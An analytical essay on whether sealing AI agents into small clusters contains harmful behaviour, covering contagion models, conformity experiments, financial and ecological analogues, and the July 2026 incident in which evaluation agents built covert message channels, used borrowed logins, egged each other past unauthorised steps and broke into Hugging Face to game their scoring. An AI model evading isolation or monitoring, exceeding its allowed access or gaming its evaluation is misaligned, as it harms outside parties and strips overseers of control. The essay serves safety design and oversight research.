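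A company that partly isolates its agents, grouping them tightly but leaving the groups overlapping, may therefore make complex contagion worse. But Banerjee and Moghaddas cite research on human networks which found that tight grouping helps something spread only when people almost never adopt it without reinforcement and nearly always adopt it with reinforcement. Their simulation also converted each agent's share of believing neighbours into a number out of ten, so it assumed that only the share matters. Baumann and Starnini found that this assumption is false for Mistral 7B.

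### Committed minorities and hubs

A committed minority is a set of agents that always push the same behaviour. They can be scattered at random, like the bad agents so far, or placed in chosen positions. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns an established convention.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues measured it with the naming game in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026). In each encounter, two agents each choose one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose points otherwise, and each agent remembers its last five encounters. To simulate up to 100,000 agents, the researchers used tables of the probability that a model chooses each word given each possible memory. The tables came from four older models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4.

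They compared four network shapes. In one, every agent could meet every other. In another, each agent had exactly four contacts. The remaining two had at least four contacts per agent and a varying number of hubs. For the tests of critical mass, 10,000 agents began in full agreement on one word, and the researchers looked for the share of committed agents that overturned it in half the runs. The medians in the two networks with unequal numbers of contacts were:

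| Position of the committed agents | Network with large hubs | Network with few hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

In the network with large hubs, an attacker would need to take over about 260 of the 10,000 agents if it could target the hubs, and about 1,600 if it had to choose agents at random.

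Most of this difference disappears if we count links instead of agents. Given how the links are distributed in the network with large hubs, the best-connected 2.6 percent of agents have about 16 percent of all link ends. A random 16 percent of agents also have 16 percent, and the least-connected 35 percent have about 17 percent. In the other network, all three figures are about 13 percent. The attacker seems to need a fixed share of the conversation, whether it comes from a few talkative agents or many quiet ones. (These medians pool four models that behaved very differently, so the close match may owe something to luck.)

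If that is right, limiting how often any one agent can interact would remove much of the advantage of attacking hubs. Microsoft Research recommended similar limits against simple contagion. Sealed clusters of ten also limit hubs, since no agent in them can have more than nine contacts.

Passaro and colleagues also tested whether extra links protect a convention when the committed agents are in random positions. Each model had a favoured word in each pair, the one that a fully connected population tended to settle on. The table gives the median critical mass for overturning the favoured word and the other one:

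| Model and established word | Four contacts each | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, favoured | 12.8% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4, other | 10.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o, favoured | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o, other | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B, favoured | 42.2% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B, other | 7.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, favoured | 30.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, other | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In five of the eight cases, the critical mass rose in the predicted order across all four networks, from the one where each agent had four contacts to the fully connected one. For QwQ's favoured words there was no clear trend, and for Llama's other words the network's shape made no significant difference. For Llama's favoured words the order was reversed, and the convention was easiest to overturn in the fully connected network. More links usually protected a convention, but a company could not rely on this without testing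 its own model.

Chance probably explains part of the usual pattern. If 10 percent of agents are committed and each agent has four contacts, about 5 percent of ordinary agents will have committed agents as at least half of their contacts. In a fully connected network, the share is close to 10 percent for every agent.

Agents in small clusters are exposed to the same local bad luck, but Passaro and colleagues did not test disconnected clusters. In a sparse connected network, the unlucky agents change first and then help change their neighbours, until the whole population flips. In a sealed cluster of ten agents, the change would stop at those ten. Their results therefore support the view that small clusters tip more easily, but do not measure how much harm follows.

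Stability can also protect harmful conventions. For three of the four models, agents agreed fastest in the fully connected network and took up to 12 times as long in the network where each had four contacts. If the convention is harmful, such as keeping prices high, a dense network would usually reach it sooner and then be harder to move away from it.

### What a group settles on depends on its size

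Conventions can also go wrong without any committed agents. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) used the same game and the same four models, with every agent able to meet every other. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had. It could also reverse that preference, or create one where single agents had none. For the words "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences, but groups of Phi-4 and QwQ settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama on "his".

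Early luck decides the outcome in a small group, because a word that gets a slight lead soon fills most agents' memories. In a larger group, early luck averages out and the group settles on the word the model's agents collectively prefer. For one pair of words, GPT-4o groups settled on the same word in 63 percent of runs at the smallest of four group sizes, and in 72, 98 and 100 percent at the three larger sizes. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

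Suppose one of two conventions is harmful. A large enough network will always settle on the one its agents collectively prefer, while some small clusters will settle on the other by accident. If the agents prefer the harmless convention, isolation lets some clusters adopt the harmful one. If they prefer the harmful convention, isolation lets some clusters avoid it. Isolation is therefore useful when a company does not know what its agents will prefer as a group, because it can keep a harmful preference from prevailing everywhere, but it is counterproductive when the company already knows that the preference is good.

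A company could find out by running the agents beforehand, provided it tests the right number of them. For one pair of words, Llama groups reversed the preference of single agents only when they had six or more members, so a test with five would have missed it. Clusters have an advantage here, because a company can cheaply test a group of ten at its real size hundreds of times. Testing a network of 1,000 costs much more per run, although it may need fewer runs.

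The harm in these experiments is harm in name only. In the announcement by City St George's, University of London, Quadir explains that the bias is a mismatch between what single agents prefer and what the group chooses, and that this mismatch need not conflict with human values. The game also gives agents no reason to think one convention worse than another.

### Harm that stays after the pressure has gone

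In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on topics where models do have preferences, using 100 pairs of opposing opinions, most of them political. In the main experiments, 50 copies of one model each held an opinion. At each step, one agent saw a list of the opinions all the others supported, without any reasons, and chose again.

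Let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone supports B to +1 if everyone supports A. The chance that an agent chose A closely followed

P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

where tanh is a standard S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the agent conforms, and h is its own bias towards A. Suppose h is zero and 75 percent of the others support A, so that m = 0.5. If β is 2, the agent chooses A 88 percent of the time, and the majority grows. If β is 0.5, it does so only 62 percent of the time, and the majority shrinks. The dividing line is β = 1.

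Above that line, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members would otherwise reject. This happens if the bias is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh reverses tanh. For β = 2 the limit is 0.27. An agent with that much bias picks its preferred opinion 74 percent of the time when the others are evenly split, so a fairly strong leaning towards the right answer may not rescue a group that has started out wrong.

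This can happen for more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, about 60 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 30 percent with GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it holds the opinion opposite to the one it would reach from an even start, whether or not that opinion is harmful.

They then added stubborn agents and later removed them. On one question about gender, 35 stubborn agents flipped the 50 ordinary ones, which kept the new opinion after the 35 were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. In some other cases, stubborn agents numbering less than 10 percent of the group were enough. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's temperature forecasts, too, once all the agents agreed, they kept agreeing when no committed agents were left.

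Even if no agent remembers the attack, removing the attacker may therefore not undo it, because each ordinary agent still sees a bad majority and helps to maintain it.

Larger groups were no safer. When De Marzo and colleagues varied the group from 20 to 500 agents, conformity stayed level or rose slightly, and the agents' own bias tended to weaken. They suggest that an agent's own opinion has less influence when it sees a longer list of other opinions. These groups were all fully connected, so the number of contacts grew with group size and the two effects can't be separated.

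Their formula also implies that small clusters recover from bad behaviour more easily. With β = 2 and a bias of 0.1 towards good behaviour, an agent facing an even split chooses well 60 percent of the time. A network of 1,000 such agents that has gone bad will in practice stay bad, because hundreds of them would have to change by chance at about the same time. In a cluster of ten, only five have to. Counting ten agent choices as one round, an exact calculation shows that a wholly bad cluster of ten takes an average of about 67 rounds to return to an even split, while a wholly good one takes about 1,150 rounds to decline that far.

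So small clusters go wrong more easily, but they can also recover without help if each agent is even slightly inclined toward the right behaviour. The table of clusters that tip at a 30 percent threshold doesn't account for this recovery, because it counts a tipped cluster as permanently tipped. Recovery would fail if the agents that caused the harm stayed in the cluster and never changed their behaviour.

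### Counting heads or weighing evidence

The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments had only other agents' opinions to go on. A good argument might persuade a group to reject a bad majority view, and Anthropic tested something close to this in its August 2026 report on multi-agent systems. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held private facts, and together these supported the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

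A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 percent of 400 trials, but groups of the other models did so in only 17 to 36 percent, even though their members together had every fact they needed. Anthropic compares this with research on people, who tend not to mention facts that only they know, or not to press them once the others seem to agree.

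The correction could have spread through the links in these groups, but it mostly did not. This weakens the case for large networks, which depends on good agents outweighing bad ones, and shows that groups as small as four can also fail this way. Anthropic did not vary group size, so the test cannot show whether small clusters or large networks contain harm better.

More capable models did better in Anthropic's test, whereas De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models within a family tended to follow the majority more closely. The tasks differ enough to explain this. Following the majority may be sensible when a model has only a list of opinions to read. In Anthropic's test, models also had evidence to weigh against the majority, and more capable models should be better at weighing it.

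*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) gives the minimum number of contacts an agent needs for the majority to reach a chosen level of reliability, assuming that the contacts err independently. If each contact is right 80 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 90 percent of the time and a majority of nine 98 percent. A cluster of ten already gives each agent nine contacts, so a network of 1,000 could add very little reliability. Copies of one model probably make the same mistakes, so extra contacts would help less than these figures suggest in both small clusters and large networks.

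More contacts also give simple contagion more routes, so resisting harm that spreads by majority conflicts with resisting simple contagion. The same analysis found that in its simplest model this conflict disappears if each agent can send only a fixed amount, however many others it can reach. An agent could then read from many sources, but no single agent could flood the network.

### An early case for connection

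An older experiment is the closest thing to direct evidence that a connected group resists bad behaviour. Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, let ten agents running on Claude 2.1 talk in pairs of their own choosing for 30 rounds. Some of them then played a game in which two players each receive $100 and decide how much to put into a shared pot. The pot grows by 30 percent and the players split it equally. Each dollar put in returns only 65 cents to its contributor, so a selfish player puts in nothing, but if both put in everything, each ends up with $130.

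The researchers had agents play against a selfish newcomer and measured how much less they contributed afterwards. Agents with no earlier conversations cut their contributions by $38.50 on average, from $72.50 to $34. Agents from the group of ten cut theirs by $20.25 in one set of games and $13.25 in another. Other agents with no earlier conversations, who next met an affected player, also cut their contributions, from $80 to $27. In the group of ten, meeting an affected player had no effect.

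Lai and colleagues conclude that collectives may protect their members from "poisoning", but the two conditions differed in more than their links. The agents in the group had 30 rounds of friendly conversation in their memory, while the strangers had none. One agent explained its $100 contribution by citing its partner's "thoughtful commitment to the greater good" in their earlier talks. The second set of games began with two agents that had never spoken to each other, and they contributed more before meeting the selfish player than a pair that had spoken often.

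Conversation history therefore seems to explain the resistance better than links do. One test would be to give an isolated agent a transcript of the same friendly conversations. If it then resisted the selfish player equally well, a company could get the benefit without connecting its agents. Even if the links did matter, the experiment would not support building one large network, because the group that resisted well had only ten agents.

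## Whether clusters meant to be separate stay separate

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that cluster boundaries cut the links between clusters, which is the second premise of the case for isolation. Nominal isolation is the separation a system is designed to have, and effective isolation is the separation it has in operation.

Clusters that are separate in a company's plan may be connected in practice. If 1,000 agents are divided into 100 clusters of ten, only 4,500 pairs of agents are meant to be able to influence each other. If all the agents can also read from and write to one shared folder, that number rises to 499,500, even though the plan still shows 100 clusters.

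### Paths that need no messages

To find out how isolated its agents really are, a company has to look for paths other than messages. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* suggests an order for the search. It divides an agent system along five boundaries and classifies each failure by the boundary that gave way first. The survey is about keeping a single system safe, but two clusters can also meet at each of these boundaries:

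| Boundary | What should hold there | How it can join two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | What a user writes stays a request and does not override the agent's standing rules | An employee who works with both clusters pastes an answer from one into the other |
| Agent and tool | A tool adds to what the agent can do without steering its decisions | Both clusters use one database, and one cluster changes what the other gets back |
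| Agent and execution | A check can stop a decision before it becomes an action | One cluster changes code or files that the other depends on |
| Agent and agent | One agent's message informs another without commanding it | An agent in one cluster saves a note in a memory that a later agent in the other cluster reads |
| System and environment | Web pages, documents and emails stay things to read and do not become orders | Both clusters read the same public page, which one of them has edited |

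Two agents that never run at the same time can still be linked, because a stored note can outlast the agent that wrote it. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found that a goal can pass through stored memory or ordinary files to a later agent that began without it. Shutting down a cluster therefore doesn't cut these links unless someone also clears what it stored.

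Training data fits the five boundaries less neatly. The survey mentions poisoned training data only briefly, at the boundary between user and agent. But what agents in one cluster write may end up in their successors' training data, and the new model may then run in every cluster. This path is slow, but barriers between running agents do not block it.

Some harm reaches several clusters without starting in any of them. Anderson distinguishes between harm that spreads from agent to agent and harm that many agents pick up in a shared environment, such as a company's main code repository or a popular website. If an outsider wrote the harmful text in that environment, this is common-cause failure, and the clusters would fail together even if no agent could reach another.

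In the survey's terms, a transfer across a cluster's boundary breaks isolation only if it gains more trust, authority, capability or reach than the interface allows. A cluster could accept an outside document and stay safe from a hostile instruction in it if its agents read the document without following its instructions. That rule wouldn't protect them from a wrong figure in the same document, because an agent can believe the figure while using the document as intended.

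### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI unintentionally ran a very large test of isolation. It had launched tens of thousands of agents to measure its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone, as a cluster of one.

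Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the incident from about 1,300 transcripts. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. They warn that some errors probably remain.

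The separation failed because all the agents installed software through one shared service that did not keep its users apart, and some agents began leaving messages there.

About 1,200 agents used the main channel between July 8 and July 13 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way and were looking for another way to get a passing score. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the channel for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent took part, some only briefly.

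Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, when one asked whether anybody had a file it was missing. In early July, heavy use by agents crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and resumed the tests on July 7. The earliest agents in Wijk and colleagues' records started at about 21:00 that day. By 17:00 the next day, some agents were communicating again. That night, an agent unaware of their channel opened another, which became the main one. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

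Most agents never used the channel. If there were 20,000 agents (OpenAI has not published the number), the 1,200 that used it were 6 percent of the total. The rest stayed isolated, or at least did not detect that isolation had failed. But 1,200 agents sharing one channel form nearly 720,000 pairs that could communicate, and the design allowed for none. The damage also fell largely on a company that wasn't running any of the agents, so a count of affected agents would understate it.

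The clusters couldn't have been made smaller, because each already had only one agent. Under the leakage rule, an outbreak among single-agent clusters dies out only if each affected agent affects fewer than one other on average. A single post on a channel that hundreds of agents read can affect many more.

### Why so many agents joined

The 90 percent figure looks like evidence of extremely strong contagion, but some of it may have other causes.

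One reason agents might behave alike without contact is a shared trigger. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents that had never been in contact were stuck in the same way. About 95 percent of the agents involved also ran on the same model, an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so many of them might have reacted alike without contact.

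In May, an agent that lacked access to a file it needed searched for it on Hugging Face, using a login that was not its own. According to OpenAI's technical report, the idea came from the agent's own reasoning. The report mentions no prompting by other agents.

Self-selection is another possible cause. As Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the channel unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. The 90 percent figure would then apply to agents with that inclination, and an agent picked at random would probably have joined less often. Some agents found the channel but refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

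But neither the trigger nor self-selection explains the timing. On July 11, participation in the attack rose from about 20 percent of the agents on the channel to more than 90 percent, after one agent reported a first success and another confirmed it. Many of these agents had found the channel well before then, and their tasks were no more impossible than they had been the day before, so the main change was in what other agents were telling them.

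The agents seem to have passed on mostly news of an opportunity. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. The model labelled 97 as wanting information about the scoring or access to it, 25 as having an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help the others. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely. An agent that attacks because it has learned that an attack might work may need to hear that only once, which is closer to simple contagion than to following a majority.

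Agents also influenced each other through instructions. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the channel while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent had stopped because the next step was unauthorised, but carried on after another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Agents could also restrain each other. When one agent asked whether it might email the owner of a dataset, another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

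The trigger and self-selection probably explain which agents reached the channel, and influence explains why so many of them then attacked the same company at the same time. Effective isolation would have left many agents trying to cheat alone. That would still be a problem, but a smaller one, because Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even very long-running single agents of similar ability probably would not have reached.

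### Weak isolation, or agents too capable for it

Of the two ways to read this incident, the one more favourable to isolation is that OpenAI had too little of it. The first channel, in May, did not require a break-in. People also missed warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on June 27, responders traced suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI says one of its teams had seen an agent using such a board in late May, but that the leaders who handled the crash in July did not know how much the agents were communicating.

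Accounts differ on what happened next. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes OpenAI discovering the messages in early July, shutting the channel down and failing to keep it shut. In OpenAI's later account, the wipe was a side effect of repairing the service. The evidence against isolation is much stronger if the agents defeated a deliberate attempt to separate them than if they returned to a channel whose importance the people in charge had not understood. OpenAI did block some specific routes during the repair, so the case falls somewhere between the two. *What happened OpenAI and HuggingFace*, a critical commentary, mostly blames the decision to let the same models carry on afterwards.

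OpenAI had also switched off protections that its products normally have. In preliminary tests after the incident, the products' software and standing instructions reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

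The less favourable reading is that agents this capable will find a way through almost any barrier. The agents were communicating again within a day of the restart, and two groups set up channels separately. They also got into production systems at Hugging Face and later into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, so the failures weren't limited to a carelessly built test environment. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months.

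Anthropic's agents have done this as well as OpenAI's. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran 122 cybersecurity tests with seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anderson reports that Mythos 5 agents used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs. Those runs were connected through the public internet, which no company can rebuild or wipe.

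The July incident provides little evidence about how well strong separation works, because OpenAI had not tried it. But it shows that a company can't rely on separation it hasn't checked, or assume that closing one path is enough.

OpenAI is now putting risky agents behind several independent barriers. It has removed the shared service from the research environment and is developing tools that use its own models to test the barriers regularly. These changes could make a large difference, but much of the benefit depends on agents being unable to share what they find. Suppose 10,000 agents each have to get past two barriers in turn, with a 1 in 1,000 chance at each. If they all work alone, each has a one in a million chance of getting out, and the chance that at least one does is about 1 percent.

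About ten agents should get past the first barrier. If they leave word of how they did it, and 1,200 others follow them through, the second barrier has to withstand about 1,200 attempts instead of ten. The chance that at least one succeeds is now

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

Keeping agents apart therefore also protects the barrier between all of them and the outside world. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model because they may all try the same things.

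### Leakage that agents look for

The earlier calculations treated leakage as a fixed number, such as 0.05. That is reasonable for accidents, like an employee pasting text into the wrong window, but not for agents that search for a link between clusters, because how hard they search depends on their situation.

OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the channel as their tasks got harder and as they did more reasoning. An agent has no reason to look for help if its task is easy, and no time to look if it stops early. So a company could measure almost no leakage among agents doing routine work. If it then gave the same agents an impossible task and several days to solve it, leakage could rise well above the level below which an outbreak dies out.

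Leakage also depends on how many agents are looking for a path out of their cluster. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one, a trial with 100 agents will find no leak about 90 percent of the time. With 10,000 agents, at least one is practically certain to find a path, and once that agent has left a message there, the others can find it much more easily. A company that wants a realistic estimate of leakage would have to test large numbers of its most capable agents on tasks they can't finish.

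Dividing agents into smaller clusters could make this worse. Small clusters ask for outside help because they lack skills and files, and the same gaps also leave more agents stuck.

Agents' tendency to look for unauthorised channels can also persist after a repair. OpenAI's rebuild wiped the messages, but the research model had been in training while the earlier channel existed. In one of the training runs that contributed to the model, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, while the more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Anderson adds that whenever operators clear away groups of agents, the persistent and well-hidden groups are the most likely to re-form. He also expects accounts of the incident to enter future models' training data, but doubts that this alone will have a large effect.

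A company can also reduce leakage by giving agents less reason to look for links. OpenAI is extending training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Cotra's objection to relying on barriers supports this approach, since she expects agents with the same motives to keep searching for holes. If the training works, it should lower leakage on every path, including those nobody has found.

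A channel that the company provides and monitors might also help, by giving a stuck agent a legitimate place to ask questions. But using it may lead agents to improvise channels of their own. OpenAI believes its models began doing this because it had trained them to work together through an approved channel.

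## What separation costs in warnings, repair and shared work

Sealing off a cluster of agents keeps out help as well as harm. The third premise of the case for isolation is that the links it cuts would have carried more harm than help, but this can easily be false for warnings.

Suppose an attacker tries the same trick on 100 clusters, one after another, and each has a 20 percent chance of being fooled. If the clusters can't communicate, about 20 are fooled. If the first one fooled sets off a warning that lowers the risk for the rest to 2 percent, the total drops to about three. On average, the fifth cluster is the first to be fooled, and about two of the other 95 follow.

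The link that carries the warning may also carry harm. In the earlier example of leaky clusters of ten, each affected cluster seeded 0.37 others. That much leakage would raise the total from about three to between four and five. In this simple calculation, the link does more harm than good only if each fallen cluster brings down more than about 0.85 others. But no warning can arrive in time if the attacker strikes every cluster at once.

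Economists and ecologists have studied similar trade-offs in banks and wild animals, and some of their results carry over to AI agents.

### Losses that a group can share

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) models banks that owe one another money. Each bank must first pay its outside debts, such as deposits and wages. In normal times its income, a, slightly exceeds those outside debts, v, and the difference is its slack. If one bank suffers a loss and can't fully repay the others, they may fail too.

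If the loss is smaller than the combined slack of all n banks, n × (a − v), the safest network is the complete one, in which every bank owes every other. The banks share the loss, and only the one that suffered it fails. If the loss is larger, the complete network is among the worst possible, and every bank fails.

The table applies this result to 100 banks with a slack of 1 each, arranged either as one complete network or as ten sealed groups, each a complete network. It covers the case where the debts between banks are large enough for trouble to spread.

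| Loss at one bank | Failures in one network of 100 | Failures in ten sealed groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 1 | 10 |
| 150 | 100 | 10 |

Sealed groups do better than the single network only against the largest loss, and they can do badly against several medium ones. If five banks in five different groups each lose 15, the total of 75 is within the single network's slack, so only those five banks fail. But each loss exceeds the slack of its own group, so 50 banks fail if the groups are sealed.

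Acemoglu and colleagues also show that having few links does not in itself protect a network. In a ring, where each bank owes money to just one other, a small loss does more damage than in any other network they compare, and a large loss does as much damage as in the complete network. When losses are large, networks are safer if some group of banks has very weak ties to the rest. The survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) reports that having no links at all is best if large shocks are likely, and the complete network is best if most shocks are small.

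When an AI agent fails, it can leave damage for other agents to repair. If it has corrupted 10,000 records, the others have to use their spare time to check them. Split equally in a connected network of 1,000 agents, the work would come to about ten records for each of the others. In a sealed cluster of ten, each of the other nine would have to check more than 1,100.

The comparison with banks fails for anything that agents can copy. If a bank spreads a loss of 60 across 99 others, each loses about 0.6, but if an agent sends a hostile instruction to 99 others, each receives the whole instruction. A dense network can therefore protect against overload, and perhaps against harm that spreads by majority, where well-behaved agents dilute the influence of a bad one. It does not protect against simple contagion, in which a single contact is enough to pass on the harm.

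When a bank fails, weak ties protect the other banks partly because the failed bank's depositors and staff bear some of the loss. A sealed cluster of agents may similarly protect other clusters by leaving its own users with the damage, which a count of the surviving agents would not show.

### Rescue and infection

Small animal populations sometimes die out by chance, and animals from elsewhere can resettle the empty habitat. Conservationists therefore build corridors between habitat patches, but the animals that use them may carry disease. Hess (1996), in *Disease in Metapopulation Models*, modelled both effects and found that highly contagious diseases of moderate severity were the most dangerous. Infected populations stayed large enough for carriers to reach other patches, but were weak enough to die out by chance.

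Park (2012), in *Infectious disease in animal metapopulations*, extended this model. In his main example, infected populations die out twice as fast as healthy ones, and infected arrivals have a 50 percent chance of infecting a healthy population. If the disease travels only with the animals, these values give the following long-run results:

| Movement between patches | Occupied patches, no disease present | Occupied patches, disease present | Patches with healthy populations, disease present |
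|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 3.5 | 71% | 57% | 29% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 6 | 83% | 67% | 0% |

(A movement rate of 1 is just too low to make up for the rate at which healthy populations die out.)

Up to a rate of 3, more movement only helps, because the disease can't sustain itself. Between 3 and 4, the disease takes over. Above 4, resettlement raises the number of occupied patches again, but every surviving population is infected. A conservationist might accept that outcome, but a company would not want all its clusters running and compromised. If only healthy clusters count, the best amount of contact is just below the level at which harm can keep spreading from cluster to cluster, which is the threshold of 1 from the leakage rule. A company with contact well below that level gives up help and gains nothing in return.

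Disease can also reach a patch without movement between patches. Park considers germs that survive in an empty patch and infection from another species. If these are the only routes, more movement never reduces the number of occupied patches, since isolation would not have kept the disease out. The equivalents for AI agents are a hostile file that remains after a company has reset a cluster, and a public web page that every cluster reads. Cutting the links between clusters stops them from helping each other and doesn't protect them from these sources. When disease also travels with the animals, more movement can help or hurt, depending on the rates.

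A failed cluster of AI agents is in most ways easier to replace than a lost animal population, so isolation does less harm. A company can start new agents from a stored copy of the model, without needing a healthy neighbouring cluster. It can also deliver that copy by a route that agents cannot write to, whereas animals that resettle a patch may also infect it. Recent work and lessons are harder to replace, since they may exist only in other clusters' files.

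*Disease, habitat fragmentation and conservation* points out that Hess assumed infected populations die out, when they might recover and become resistant. A cluster of agents can recover this way if someone resets it and adds a warning about what went wrong. A link could then carry that warning to clusters the harm has not reached, which favours connection.

### Finding the clusters that have gone wrong

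Before anyone can repair a cluster or warn the others, someone has to notice the problem. Suppose 3 of 100 sealed clusters have gone wrong, and the company inspects ten at random. The inspection misses the problem if all three are among the 90 clusters it leaves out, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 27%

The company would have to inspect 63 clusters to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad cluster, and 99 to have the same chance of finding all three. These numbers assume that an inspection always recognises a bad cluster.

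Harm becomes easier to find as it spreads through a connected network, but by then there is more of it. Suppose that each newly affected agent in a connected network of 1,000 affects two others in the next round, while all ten agents in one sealed cluster are affected from the start. Every agent has the same chance of being inspected in each round.

| Chance of inspection per round | Network: average rounds until discovery | Network: affected agents by then | Sealed cluster: average rounds until discovery | Sealed cluster: affected agents by then |
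|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | about 9 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 1% | 5.6 | about 70 | 10.5 | 10 |

When inspections are frequent, isolated clusters and a connected network have about the same number of affected agents at discovery. When inspections are rare, the company finds the problem in about half the time in a network, but has seven times as many agents to repair. Those agents could be anywhere in the network, and the company can't narrow the search unless it has kept records of which agents wrote to each other. A company that can inspect only a few of its agents therefore has more reason to isolate them, even though it will take longer to notice a problem in a cluster.

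Other agents can do some of the inspecting if they have links that let them compare reports. Anthropic tested this with an agent that chose routes using reports from four others, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict the honest reports, but nobody told the agent that any source might be unreliable. Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85 percent of the time as the lying rate increased, while accuracy for Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent.

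This test's baseline was a rule that ignores a source once two others contradict it. With only two sources, a contradiction shows that something is wrong but not which source to believe. A cluster with a single outside source would not notice the contradiction. Extra links can therefore improve detection, but only for models that use the contradictions.

### What agents lose by working alone

Anthropic measured what cooperation adds by having agents running on Claude Mythos Preview search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. In one version, 45 agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. In the other, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

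The cooperating agents found 266 flaws while using 27 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The independent agents found 21 while using 6.5 million. Since the cooperating agents found flaws at a fairly steady rate, they would have found about 64 after 6.5 million tokens, three times as many as the independent agents.

That overstates the benefit of cooperation. About half of the 266 flaws were outside the core code to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. In the core code alone, the cooperating agents would have found about 32 flaws for the same number of tokens, compared with 21 for the independent agents, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this measure. The rest of the advantage came from being allowed to search other code, which isolated agents could also have been allowed to do. The cooperating agents did build tools and specialise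 in particular kinds of search, and Anthropic expects such teams to outperform independent agents in future.

The cooperating agents missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. A company that wants to find as many flaws as possible may therefore do better with both methods than with either alone. But the experiment compared one team of 45 with agents working alone, so it does not show how much a company would lose by dividing the 45 into, say, five teams of nine.

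Agents found flaws without relying on each other's work, but when they do rely on it, a large team can become a burden. Anthropic also had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. As the teams grew, a smaller fraction of the agents' proposed changes made it into the shared code, and the drop was steep for two older models. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by avoiding files their teammates were working on. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got their changes accepted. Dividing a team of 80 would probably lose little if its agents barely collaborate even when connected.

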